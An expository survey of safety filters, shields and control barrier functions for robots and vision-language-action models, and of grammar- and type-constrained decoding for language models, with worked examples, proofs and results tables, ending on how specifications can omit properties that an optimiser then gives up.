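A run-time check enforces an invariant during execution, such as "the arm never touches the glass". It does not ensure that a skill achieves its symbolic effect, since a robot that never moved would satisfy many such invariants.

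### Shields, filters and backup controllers

A shield blocks or replaces a learned controller's unsafe actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a version in which the designer models the environment as a finite set of states. A program starts with every state that is not itself unsafe and repeatedly deletes any state from which no action is certain to lead to a remaining state, until there are none left to delete. The shield then allows only actions that are certain to lead to a remaining state.

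Suppose a cart is moving towards a cliff at three squares per step, with four squares left before the edge. At each step it can change its speed by at most one, and then it moves. If it keeps its speed, it will have one square left and will have to move at least two on the next step. The shield therefore blocks that action while the cart is still four squares from the edge. If the cart slows to two, it can slow to one on the next step and then stop.

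A shield can give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, as a mask does for a language model's next word, or replace an unsafe action after the policy chooses it. In both cases, the shielding program computes the safe states in advance. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a toolkit that generates the model of a grid world automatically and can assume that an opponent always makes the worst possible move for the policy. The guarantee holds only if the finite model includes everything the real environment can do.

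Robot actions are often continuous quantities, such as speeds, so a shield cannot list them one by one. A safety filter instead changes the proposed action by the smallest amount that makes it safe.

A monitor with a backup controller either lets the policy's action through unchanged or hands control to the backup. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a version called model predictive shielding, which switches to the backup whenever it cannot certify that the robot could recover from the learned action. If the backup is full braking, the monitor predicts where the proposed action would leave the robot and checks whether the brakes could still stop it from there. If not, the robot brakes now. The robot stays safe by induction, because the backup works at the start and every action the monitor allows leads to a state where the backup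 still works.

### How a control barrier function works

Most of the filters in recent robotics papers use a control barrier function. This is a function *h* of the robot's state *x* that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For a robot approaching a wall, *h* can be the distance to the wall. The filter allows an action only if

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*,

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. When *h* is large, it may fall quickly. As *h* approaches zero it must fall more and more slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all.

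The condition keeps a safe robot safe. It makes the derivative of *e*^(α*t*)*h*, which is *e*^(α*t*)(d*h*/d*t* + α*h*), at least zero. So *e*^(α*t*)*h* never decreases, and

*h*(*t*) ≥ *h*(0)*e*^(−α*t*) ≥ 0.

To apply the condition, the filter needs to know how actions affect the state. Suppose the state changes at the rate *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u* when the robot takes the action *u*. If the policy proposes *u*ₚ, the filter finds the *u* that minimises

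|*u* − *u*ₚ|², subject to ∇*h*(*x*)·(*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*) ≥ −α*h*(*x*).

The left side of the constraint is d*h*/d*t*, where ∇*h* is the rate at which *h* changes with each part of the state. The constraint is linear in *u*, so this is a quadratic program, which computers solve in milliseconds. If the proposed action already meets the constraint, the filter leaves it unchanged.

Suppose a robot is 0.5 m from a wall and α = 2 per second. If it approaches at speed *v*, its distance *d* falls at the rate *v*, so the condition becomes −*v* ≥ −2*d*, or *v* ≤ 2*d*. The robot may therefore approach at up to 1.0 m/s, and if the policy proposes 1.5 m/s, the filter reduces it to 1.0 m/s. At 0.25 m the limit is 0.5 m/s. If the robot keeps moving at the limit, after one second it is about 7 cm from the wall and moving at 0.14 m/s, and it continues to slow down without ever reaching the wall.

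A real controller acts in steps, so the filter needs a condition on the next value of *h*. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) uses

*h*ₖ₊₁ ≥ (1 − γ)*h*ₖ,

with γ no greater than 1, which keeps *h* from becoming negative. A robot that updates its speed every 0.05 seconds and obeys *v* ≤ 2*d* loses at most 10% of its distance per step, so γ = 0.1. If it updated only every 0.6 seconds, it would travel 0.6 m at its first permitted speed and hit the wall.

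### A sensor that overstates the distance

Now suppose that the robot's sensor always overstates the distance by 0.2 m. At 0.5 m it reads 0.7 m, so the filter allows 1.4 m/s. The robot now obeys

*v* = 2(*d* + 0.2),

which steers it towards the point where *d* + 0.2 = 0. That point is 0.2 m inside the wall. If the policy keeps proposing 1.5 m/s, the robot hits the wall after about 0.63 seconds, at 0.4 m/s. The filter detects no violation, because the measured distance is still 0.2 m at the moment of impact.

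A known bound on the error restores safety. If the reading *m* never overstates the distance by more than ε, then *m* − ε ≤ *d*. The filter can use *m* − ε in place of the distance, which gives

*v* ≤ α(*m* − ε) ≤ α*d*.

The robot then meets the original condition, even if the error varies within the bound. With the faulty sensor and ε = 0.2, the limit at 0.5 m is 1.0 m/s again. The margin leaves some space unused, because a robot with an accurate sensor would stop 0.2 m short of the wall. It also has to cover the worst error, which is hard to establish for a neural network that locates objects in camera images.

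### Safe now, with no safe next action

The example assumed the robot can change its speed instantly. Suppose its brakes can slow it at no more than *b* = 0.8 m/s². It needs *v*²/(2*b*) = 0.625 m to stop from 1.0 m/s, but the wall is 0.5 m away. The robot has not touched anything and *h* is still positive, yet every action it can take ends in a collision.

A better choice of *h* takes the brakes into account:

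*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*).

This is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. At 0.5 m it limits the speed to 0.89 m/s. Under full braking, the available distance and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so *h* stays constant and the robot always has at least one allowed action. Taking an allowed action therefore leaves an allowed action at the next step, a property called recursive feasibility. The induction proof in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* assumes that every safe state has an allowed action.

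For a complicated robot, such an *h* is hard to find. According to *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the main difficulty is constructing a valid *h* for actuators with limited power, and using it afterwards is comparatively easy. Constraints can also conflict. If two people approach a robot from opposite sides, it may be able to avoid either one but not both. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives conditions that rule out such conflicts in advance, but only for linear systems.

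Designers also have to decide what the robot does when the filter finds no allowed action. Zhong and colleagues propose that the robot first try to stop, then back up to the last state that had an allowed action, then generate new candidate actions, and finally ask a human to take over. Stopping counts as safe only if the designer has verified it beforehand for every state in which the robot will operate. Zhong and colleagues also recommend reporting how often the fallbacks run, because a robot can stay safe by stopping constantly and still do nothing useful.

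### Filters for vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model is a network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot actions. Three papers from 2026 add filters to one such model, π₀.₅, without retraining it. They test the filters in SafeLIBERO or in extensions of it with moving obstacles. SafeLIBERO is a set of simulated tabletop tasks with obstacles near the target or in the robot's path.

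*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) builds *h* from a map of occupied space by solving an equation whose solution is zero on the obstacles' surfaces and positive in free space. Its filter applies the safety condition at points all over the arm and on any object the arm holds.

The filter must also identify which object the robot is supposed to touch. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that one of the policy's attention heads, a component that weights parts of the image, reliably picks out the object the robot is about to approach. Their system, KNOWS, uses this head to find the target, treats everything else as an obstacle and updates the obstacles' positions at every step, but it protects only the robot's hand.

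In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026) enclose the gripper, wrist and forearm in five ellipsoids and the hazard in another. The system tracks the hazard's movement in the camera image and shifts the hazard's ellipsoid to match.

The table gives results without and with each filter, as percentages of episodes. The figures for KNOWS are averages over the paper's task groups.

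| Filter and obstacles | Collisions | Task completed | Completed without collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLPSA, static | 76.9 → 8.8 | 49.1 → 55.5 | 18.3 → 52.1 |
| KNOWS, static | 82.3 → 27.4 | 56.4 → 69.3 | 15.8 → 56.8 |
| KNOWS, moving | 76.3 → 26.9 | 69.4 → 69.1 | 21.4 → 55.8 |
| Multi-link filter, mostly moving | 65.6 → 27.3 | 62.9 → 61.4 | 29.4 → 50.4 |

The papers count collisions differently, so the rows show what each filter changed but not which filter is best. Agarwal and Raghunathan, for example, count any disturbance that moves the hazard by more than a millimetre as a collision.

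All three filters at least doubled, or nearly doubled, the share of safe completions. Wilkinson and colleagues also tested VLSA, an earlier filter that protects only the hand. It completed 68.1% of tasks, more than VLPSA, but collided in 27.0% of episodes, about three times as often as VLPSA. The two had about the same share of safe completions.

Updating the obstacles' positions matters most when the obstacles move. Park and colleagues compared KNOWS with a filter that received exact positions at the start and never updated them. With static obstacles, the policy collided in 20.8% of episodes using this filter, less often than with KNOWS. With moving obstacles, it collided in 70.8%, almost as often as with no filter.

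Agarwal and Raghunathan also tested the multi-link filter on a small physical arm. The arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed 11 tasks with the filter and 13 without.

### Why filtered robots still collide

Control barrier functions come with a proof, yet none of these filters eliminated collisions in simulation. VLPSA's proof assumes that the map shows each obstacle at least as large as it is and that the arm follows the commanded speeds closely. A fast obstacle can also require the arm to move faster than it can. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to obstacles the sensors never detected, held objects that slipped, and simulated contacts that stopped the arm from following its commands.

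The proof for the multi-link filter covers only a fixed hazard whose shape and position are known exactly. Agarwal and Raghunathan therefore treat the reduction in collisions as an experimental result, and they measured how much perception affected it. In the test where the hazard moved furthest, the robot collided in 30.3% of episodes when the filter never updated the hazard's position, 22.4% when it used camera tracking, and 18.4% when it had the hazard's exact shape and motion. Most of the collisions would therefore have happened even with perfect perception.

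Part of the reason may be that the filter leaves the elbow and upper arm unprotected and only approximates how the links move. It also executes the policy's original action unchanged when it finds no allowed action, so it gives no protection in the most difficult situations. KNOWS makes an emergency stop instead, though a moving object can still hit a stationary arm. Park and colleagues simplify the test for whether two ellipsoids overlap, and describe their *h* as a practical margin rather than a formal certificate.

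A filter can also protect the wrong object. This happened in six of Agarwal and Raghunathan's 624 episodes, because the model that names the hazard gave a plausible but incorrect name.

### Learned critics for rules in ordinary language

Geometric filters need a formula for *h*, which is awkward if users want to state their own rules. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) train a filter that accepts instructions such as "avoid the milk box and the wine bottle". It builds on Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which assigns each state the worst safety margin that the robot will experience if it acts as safely as possible from then on. If *F*(*s*, *a*) is the state that follows *s* after action *a*, this value satisfies

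*V*(*s*) = min(*h*(*s*), maxₐ *V*(*F*(*s*, *a*))).

A negative value means that failure is unavoidable. If *h* is the distance to the wall, the value for the robot with weak brakes is 0.5 − 0.625 = −0.125 m. An exact *V* would therefore identify every state from which a collision is inevitable.

Computing *V* exactly is impractical for camera images, so Tabbara and colleagues train a critic, a network that estimates the value of each proposed action. If the estimate is too low, the filter samples alternatives and picks, from those the critic rates as safe, the one closest to the original action. The guarantee depends on the critic's estimates being correct, which nobody has proved.

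On a simulated grasping task, the filter lowered the collision rate from 76% to 46%, but the success rate fell from 100% to 40%. On a wiping task, the collision rate fell from 84% to 72%, but the share of dirt removed fell from 62% to 6%. When the filter was given exact object positions, the collision rate was still 46% for grasping and 48% for wiping, so poor vision explains only some of the failures.

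The filter responded to the rule. In a test where the robot headed for one object at a time, it touched objects the rule did not mention in 74% of grasping runs and forbidden objects in 26%. With objects absent from training, it touched forbidden ones in 52%. Tabbara and colleagues state that the filter does not guarantee that the robot will obey the rule.

### When safety corrections prevent success

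A filter that prevents every collision can still keep a robot from reaching its goal. Suppose a box stands directly between the robot and the goal. The policy proposes moving forward, and as the robot nears the box, the smallest safe correction is to slow down and eventually stop. The policy then proposes the same move again, so the robot stays where it is. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) notes that filters can create such unwanted resting points, as well as endless cycles, in systems whose original controller would have reached the goal.

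A correction can also take a learned policy into situations that its training did not cover. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, placed an obstacle in the path of a real robot arm that had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer. Without a filter, the learned policy π₀.₅ completed 30% of the sponge runs and 45% of the drawer runs, but collided in every run. Adding a filter prevented every collision but cut the success rate to 5% on both tasks.

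More varied training examples recovered most of the lost performance. Huang and colleagues kept the number of demonstrations the same but had people complete the tasks along several paths. The filtered policy then succeeded in 65% of sponge runs and 75% of drawer runs. When the demonstrations went around obstacles, these rates rose to 75% and 90%. The filter was still necessary because without it the retrained policies collided in 20% to 35% of sponge runs, and more often when the obstacles were unfamiliar.

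### Feasible-future decoding

Another remedy is to consider, when choosing an action, whether the robot will still be able to finish its task. Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues proposed this approach, called feasible-future decoding, in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (October 2026). They define a safe dead end as an action that passes the immediate safety check but leaves the policy with no chance of completing the task safely. Requiring that the task can still be completed goes beyond recursive feasibility, which a robot could satisfy by standing still forever.

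Let π(*a*) be the probability that the policy assigns to action *a*, and let *R*(*a*) and *C*(*a*) be the immediate reward and safety cost. The ideal rule gives each action a weight proportional to

π(*a*) exp(β*R*(*a*) − λ*C*(*a*)) *Z*(*a*),

where β and λ set the importance of reward and cost. *Z*(*a*) is the feasible-future mass, which adds up the probabilities of all the ways in which the policy could go on to finish safely, weighted by their later rewards and costs. If β and λ are zero, *Z*(*a*) is simply the probability of safe completion after *a*.

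Suppose the policy assigns probability 0.8 to going left and 0.2 to going right, but would finish safely 10% of the time after going left and 60% after going right. Multiplying the two probabilities for each action gives weights of 0.08 for left and 0.12 for right, so the rule favours going right. If going left were a dead end, its weight would be zero, whatever probability the policy assigned to it.

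Calculating *Z* would mean simulating many futures for every action. Nguyen and colleagues' practical system, VICS-G, replaces *Z* with a rough score based on recent events, such as failed moves and collisions. VICS-G normally executes the policy's choice and considers alternatives only when there is a warning sign, such as the policy repeating a move that has just failed.

Across six combinations of simulated household tasks and policies, VICS-G reduced the average safety cost by between 1.9% and 57.5%, while the success rate stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the original policy's. The largest reduction was in an object-search task, where the cost fell from 7.97 to 3.39 and the success rate from 78.0% to 75.5%. A method that considered only immediate safety reduced the cost to 0.93, but the success rate fell to 67.5%.

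The estimate of the future may not have produced that reduction. When Nguyen and colleagues removed only the estimate, the cost on the same search task was lower and success was 3 points higher. The gain there probably comes mostly from avoiding moves that had just failed. However, the estimate did lower the cost on four of the six combinations.

The VICS-R variant comes closer to the theory by simulating four possible futures for each of up to three actions, at most once per episode. On one fetching task, it raised the share of episodes completed without any safety cost from 27.9% to 30.2%. Neither version certifies that a safe future exists. VICS-G's score is a heuristic, and if an action leads to a dead end but triggers no warning sign, the system executes it without comparing it with other actions.

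## Restricting what a language model can write, token by token

A language model writes text in tokens, which are short strings of characters. A program can therefore check each token before it enters the text, as a shield checks each of a robot's actions. This technique, constrained decoding, can force a model to write well-formed JSON or code that compiles, without retraining the model. It repeats four steps:

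1. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, including a marker that ends the text.
2. A checker sets the probability of a token to zero if no valid text could follow from it.
3. The system renormalises the remaining probabilities, which means dividing them by their sum so that they add up to 1 again.
4. The system draws one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. If it draws the end marker, it stops.

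Suppose the output must be a sum of whole numbers, with brackets allowed, such as `(1+2)+3`. The text so far is `(1`, and the model has only four candidates for the next token.

| Next token | Model's probability | A valid completion | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `)` | 0.3 | `(1)` | 0.6 |
| `+` | 0.2 | `(1+2)` | 0.4 |
| `(` | 0.1 | none | 0 |
| end of text | 0.4 | none | 0 |

Let *L* be the set of valid texts. A text *w* is a viable prefix if *wu* is in *L* for some continuation *u*. For example, `(1` is viable and `1)` is not. A mask is sound if every token it allows keeps a viable prefix viable. It is complete if it allows every token that does so.

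With a sound mask, every output that ends with the end marker is valid, as *Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) proves. The empty text is viable if *L* is not empty, and each allowed token keeps the text viable, so by induction the text is viable at every step. The mask allows the end marker only when the text is already in *L*. If the system reaches its token limit before writing the marker, the text may be viable but unfinished, such as `(1+2`.

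### Why tokens complicate the check

A grammar describes valid texts in terms of symbols such as numbers, brackets and keywords. Software usually checks a text against a grammar in two stages. A lexer groups the characters into symbols, making each symbol as long as possible, and a parser then checks that the symbols come in an order the grammar permits.

A model's tokens don't always match the grammar's symbols. One token can contain a whole symbol, such as `true`, part of one, such as `tru`, or several, such as `}]`. After reading `1`, the lexer can't yet determine whether the number is finished, because the token `2` would turn it into 12, whereas `+` would end it and start a new symbol.

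The check also has to be fast. Vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens, and running the lexer and parser on each one would take seconds per step. Practical systems therefore prepare tables in advance, which can introduce errors. *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Bhat, Dandu and colleagues, 2027) reports that earlier tests found published systems that let invalid text through, blocked valid tokens, or never finished preparing their tables for some simple grammars.

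### The GreatGramma proof

GreatGramma, an algorithm from 2025, builds its tables from standard automata, which are simple abstract machines for recognising text. For each lexer state and token, a table lists the symbols that the token completes, followed by one symbol that could come next. GreatGramma then works out in advance what the parser would do with them. After `1`, for example:

- The mask always allows `+`, because a plus sign may follow any number.
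- It never allows `(`, because an opening bracket cannot directly follow a number.
- It allows `)` only if an earlier bracket is still open, which it has to look up while the model is writing.

Bhat and colleagues, whose conference paper is due in January 2027, wrote the checker in Lean and proved it sound and complete. This means that after any viable prefix *w*, the checker allows a token *v* exactly when some continuation *u* makes *wvu* valid, and allows the end marker exactly when *w* itself is valid. They know of no earlier machine-checked proof that covers a whole constrained-decoding algorithm.

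The proof exposed a bug in the published construction, which always allowed the text to end when the lexer's automaton was in its start state. This rule was meant to permit empty text, but the automaton can also return to its start state partway through a symbol. For example, the pattern `(ab)*a` matches `a`, `aba`, `ababa` and so on. Its automaton returns to the start state after reading `ab`, so the published version allowed the text to end there, with the symbol incomplete. Bhat and colleagues fixed this by adding a separate start state that the lexer cannot return to partway through a symbol.

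The theorem also assumes that the language has a whitespace character that always ends the current symbol and that the parser ignores. The original paper left this assumption implicit. A space between the keyword `let` and the name `x`, for example, keeps them from merging into the single name `letx`. Because such a character lets any symbol follow any other, the checker can look one symbol ahead instead of considering every possible future. Python and YAML may violate the assumption because whitespace can change a text's meaning in those languages.

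The proof also makes three smaller assumptions: every character is also a token, no symbol is empty, and the lexer and parser have no dead ends. Someone has to prove all of these for each new grammar, and Bhat and colleagues did so for a simple JSON-like language. Their proof starts from a given lexer and parser, so it does not show that the two match the grammar the user intended. One part of the verified program also takes exponential time, because they preferred a clear proof to a fast search.

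How the grammar is written can also affect speed. Alpay and Senturk prove that two grammars for the same language always give the same mask but can require very different amounts of work. For example, a grammar for strings of the letters *a* and *b* can add one letter at a time, which takes constant work per letter. Another grammar for the same strings can build each one by joining two shorter strings. A checker that records every way of doing this must add *t*(*t* − 1)/2 entries at letter *t*, or 4,950 at the hundredth letter.

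### How masking distorts the output

Even a perfect mask changes which valid texts the model tends to write. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an example in which there are 17 valid five-bit strings, 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1.

Suppose the model is equally likely to choose 0 or 1 for each bit. Without the mask, each of the 32 possible strings has probability 1/32, so each of the 17 valid strings should have probability 1/17 once the invalid ones are excluded. But the mask allows both 0 and 1 as the first bit, so each keeps its probability of 1/2. After a 0, the mask forces four more zeros. The string 00000 therefore has probability 1/2, and each of the other 16 valid strings has probability 1/32.

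A formula shows where the extra probability comes from. Let *p*(*x*) be the model's own probability of writing the text *x*, and let αₜ be the total probability it gives to the allowed tokens at step *t*. Renormalising divides by αₜ at each step, so the masked probability is

*q*(*x*) = *p*(*x*)/(α₁α₂…αₙ).

For 00000, α is 1 at the first step and 1/2 at each of the other four, so *q* = (1/32) × 16 = 1/2. For a string starting with 1, α is always 1. Masking therefore favours the texts in which it intervened most. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) describes this as a tax that accumulates at every step where the model gives valid tokens little probability.

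In code, distortion can produce a valid program that does the wrong thing. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdapTrack*, asked a model to complete a call that computes the rank of a matrix in PyTorch 2.0. The model gave a probability of 57.44% to `matrix_rank`, which that version no longer has, and 19.21% to the correct replacement, `linalg.matrix_rank`. It gave only 0.20% to `matrix_power`, which multiplies a matrix by itself.

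The mask could not block the token `matrix`, because `matrix_power` is a valid name. After `matrix_`, the model assigned 99.59% probability to `rank`, which the mask then blocked, leaving `power` as the main option. With masking, the model wrote `matrix_power` 57.70% of the time.

### Correcting the distortion

The exact correction multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the model, continuing without restrictions after that token, would produce a valid text. This is the same idea as the feasible-future mass for robots. In the five-bit example, that chance is 1/16 after a 0 and 1 after a 1. The corrected weights are therefore 1/32 and 1/2, which renormalise to the correct probabilities, 1/17 and 16/17.

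Counting valid strings is not enough in general, because the chance of completing a valid text also depends on the model. In an example from Alpay and Senturk, the only valid texts are `a` and `ba`. The model starts with `a` 60% of the time and then stops 10% of the time. It starts with `b` 40% of the time and then completes `ba` only 1% of the time. It therefore writes `a` with probability 0.06 and `ba` with probability 0.004, so `ba` should make up 6.25% of valid outputs. Masking raises this to 40%.

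Calculating the exact chance that a partial text will end up valid is impractical for a real model, because it would mean adding up the probabilities of all possible valid continuations. The simplest alternative is to let the model write freely and discard invalid texts. This gives exactly the right distribution, but if one text in a thousand is valid, it takes a thousand attempts on average to get a valid one.

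Other methods adjust the model's probabilities as they find dead ends. ASAp, from 2024, records each dead end and makes later samples less likely to head towards it. AdapTrack can also go back within a single text. Once it has found that `matrix_rank` is unavailable, it lowers the probability that the name starts with `matrix` from 60.46% to 0.55%. It then keeps that token with probability 0.55/60.46, or about 0.9%, and otherwise returns to that point and chooses another. On real code from GitHub that used outdated calls, AdapTrack completed up to 39% more calls correctly than masking did. On general programming problems, the gain was at most 8%. The correction is not exact because it uses only the dead ends found so far.

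Özgü and colleagues instead estimate the chance of a valid ending with a small learned model called SHIM. They have the language model write 1,000 texts without a mask and record which ones are valid. SHIM learns to predict this from the parser state, the lexer state and the next token. During constrained decoding, the system multiplies each allowed token's probability by SHIM's estimate. The mask stays in place, so a bad estimate can make the output less natural but not invalid.

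The table gives averages over 14 grammars for logical formulas. Divergence measures the distance from the correct distribution, where 0 is a perfect match. Masking would have a divergence of about 0.47 in the five-bit example.

| Method | Average divergence | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| Masking with SHIM | 0.038 | 2.52 |

ASAp improves with more samples, but Özgü and colleagues stopped it at 100 per grammar because of the computation required, so the experiment does not show how low its divergence could get. On a full grammar for database queries, it took about 84 minutes to produce a single sample. SHIM came closer to the correct distribution than masking on 12 of the 14 grammars, but did worse on one of three database queries for which all the methods were comparable. The experiment did not test whether the formulas or queries were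 correct, and a method that matches the model's distribution will still produce wrong ones if the model favors them.

*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) pairs the language model with a simpler model for which the chance of a valid ending can be calculated exactly. This requires learning an approximation of the language model itself, whereas SHIM learns only the correction.

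### Constraining types and meaning

Common grammars cannot express rules such as "declare every variable before using it". In one test, a grammar for a small programming language accepted the words "Here is an equivalent refactored version of the program", because they could be read as a series of function calls.

*ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that checks the meaning of unfinished programs. The system represents the text so far as the set of all programs that could begin that way, removes those that break the rules, and checks whether any remain. Suppose the task is to write a sum of odd numbers with an even total, and the text so far is `1+2`. Adding `+` would fix the second number as 2, which is even, so the system blocks it. Adding another `2` is allowed, because the text could still become `1+221`.

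The set of possible programs is usually infinite, but ChopChop can store it as a finite structure that refers to itself. For example, "a sum is a number, or a sum plus a number" describes every sum. Users write functions that remove invalid programs from this structure, and ChopChop applies these functions before each new token.

In one application, ChopChop requires the model's output to be equivalent to a given program. It applies rewrite rules, such as *x* + *y* → *y* + *x*, to that program to build a compact collection of equivalent versions. The model can write only programs in this collection, so the guarantee depends on the rules being correct. It therefore cannot write equivalent programs that the rules do not reach, including most that use a different algorithm.

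The other application enforces types in a subset of TypeScript. No such function can remove exactly the programs with type errors, because the well-typed ones do not fit the kind of structure ChopChop uses. Its type mask is therefore complete but not sound, meaning that it keeps every well-typed program but also some ill-typed ones. ChopChop checks the finished program before returning it, so the output is still guaranteed to have correct types.

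Nagy and colleagues tested three models from 2023, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, at five levels of randomness. The table gives the share of successful runs.

| Restriction | Equivalent program | TypeScript that compiles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.3% | 72.3% |
| Grammar only | 26.0% | 60.3% |
| ChopChop's full check | 82.7% | 86.3% |

Some of the remaining failures were programs that the model could not finish. In one case, a model constrained only by the grammar declared a variable as constant and later tried to change it. ChopChop would block the change, but by then the whole program would depend on changing the variable. Models that got stuck this way often added useless comments or blank space until time ran out. The full check typically added 50 to 230 milliseconds per token, while the largest model took 81 milliseconds to produce one.

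### When constraints make code worse

The grammar alone lowered the success rate on TypeScript because it covered only part of the language and blocked programs that would have compiled. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario et al., June 2026) measured how much damage such an incomplete mask can do.

They first tested an existing type mask for TypeScript on six models. In every setting, the models passed the tests at least as often without the mask as with it, and nearly always significantly more often. The best model, Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, solved 82.3% of one set of problems without the mask and 72.3% with it.

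The mask does not support calling a function before the line that defines it, although TypeScript allows this. In one solution, the model began writing a call to `isPalindrome`, which it would have defined further down. After `is`, the mask ruled out that name, so the model wrote `isNaN`, which checks whether a value is not a number. The program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other runs, the same kind of substitution made the model repeat itself until it reached the limit. The mask's type checker rejected 982 (23%) of the 4,231 compiling programs that the smallest model wrote without the mask.

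Training the models to write code that the mask accepts narrowed the gap between their scores with and without the mask. The Qwen model's score with the mask rose from 72.3% to 77.6%, still below the 82.0% it reached without it. For the smallest model, the gap nearly closed, but mainly because its score without the mask fell.

Biagiola and colleagues tested completeness directly using TOML, a simple format for configuration files. They compared a complete grammar with versions that each left out one feature. The table shows the share of files that exactly matched the reference.

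| Model | No mask | Complete grammar | No space allowed before `=` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 31.3% | 48.1% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 40.3% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, 80 billion | 62.5% | 62.5% | 1.9% |

The complete grammar helped the smallest model most, improving its score by 54%. The largest model made almost no syntax errors, so there was little for the grammar to fix. But forbidding one optional space cut the largest model's score by 97%, even though `a=1` and `a = 1` mean the same thing. Most of its attempts then ran out of time or tokens. Forbidding comments did not harm any model's performance.

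Masks help stronger models less, but a flawed mask can still hurt their performance a great deal. If a mask cannot be complete, it is safer to let the model write freely, check the finished program, and try again if the check fails. The model can then use features that the mask would have blocked, provided the final checker supports them.

### Valid text that never ends

Even if a mask keeps every prefix viable, the text may never end. In the grammar for sums, the model could write opening brackets forever, because it could always close them later. In practice, the system stops at a token limit and has to discard the unfinished text.

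Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025) obtain a strong guarantee in *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, although this gap remains. Their system, built at Netflix, writes scripts for new abilities in a computer game. The scripts use a restricted version of the programming language Lua, without recursive calls or missing values and with a limit on how many times loops can run. Its parser tracks which variables exist and their types, and allows only text that fits. They prove that every script the system finishes writing will run to completion in the game without errors.

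The theorem does not guarantee that the system will finish writing a script. Li and colleagues limited each script to 1,500 tokens, and every failure in their tests was a script that reached this limit unfinished, usually because the model had begun to repeat itself. The system wrote 7.64 tokens per second with constraints, compared with 18.89 without them.

A script that runs without errors can also do the wrong thing, such as healing an enemy that it was supposed to poison. The same limit applies on a smaller scale to TOML, whose grammar cannot express the rule that a file may not define the same key twice. Of 102 invalid files that the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote without a mask, 66 had this error, so even the complete grammar would have allowed them.

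### Models that write in any order

Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill them in any order rather than from left to right, so the text so far has gaps in the middle and checking prefixes is not enough. Mündler, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars*, check whether the gaps can still be filled to give a valid text.

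Suppose the model has written this much of a C++ function, where □ marks a gap:

`int □ () { □ 2; }`

The model can fill the first gap with `foo`, because the result could become `int foo() { return 2; }`. It cannot use `foo()`, because no way of filling the other gap would make `int foo()()` valid. The system checks this by building an automaton that accepts every text that filling the gaps could produce, then combining it with the grammar to see whether any text satisfies both.

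Mündler and colleagues prove that the method is sound and complete for a given grammar, but they assume each gap can hold text of any length. A diffusion model has a fixed number of blanks, so the check can approve a gap that is too small for any valid filling.

The same method works for ordinary models that fill several gaps in existing code. The table gives averages over four diffusion models and five ordinary ones.

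| Task in C++ | Valid syntax, without → with constraints | Tests passed, without → with constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion models write a function | 26.0% → 99.5% | 6.7% → 8.7% |
| Ordinary models fill three gaps | 29.3% → 91.1% | 9.1% → 11.8% |

Nearly all the diffusion models' functions became syntactically valid, but few passed the tests. One reason is that when the model keeps proposing invalid text, the system fills the gaps with random text that fits the grammar. Without this fallback, 42.1% of the functions were valid and 8.1% passed the tests. The random text therefore accounts for most of the improvement in syntax but less than a third of the improvement in working code.

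## Specifications that leave out what mattered

A checker guarantees only the properties in the specification. In the lift example, the description sets no limit on how many people the lift can hold. If the real lift holds only one, the checker could still accept a plan that puts two people in it at once.

The original eight-action plan still works, because the lift delivers A before it goes back for B. The shortened seven-action plan fails at step 4, where B tries to board while A is still inside. The validator accepts both plans because the description allows both. It would reject the shorter one only if the description made an empty lift a precondition for boarding.

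The machine-checked proof that no plan has fewer than seven actions also applies only to the description. In the real lift, each passenger needs a separate trip of four actions, so the minimum is eight and the original plan was already optimal.

### Why an optimiser gives up unwritten properties

Leaving the plan alone would have respected the capacity limit by accident. An optimiser tends to break such limits, because respecting them usually costs something. Let *F* be the set of artefacts that satisfy the written specification, and *G* the part of *F* that also has some unwritten property. Since *G* lies inside *F*, the best scores satisfy

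max *S* over *F* ≥ max *S* over *G*.

If the best scores in *F* and *G* differ, every top-scoring artefact in *F* lacks the property. In the lift example, the shortest plan in *F* has seven actions and the shortest in *G* has eight. A weak optimiser might never find the seven-action plan, but a strong one will, so better models make losing the property more likely.

Old programs have many properties of this kind, because their maintainers have often adapted them over the years to undocumented conditions, such as a supplier whose files contain blank lines.

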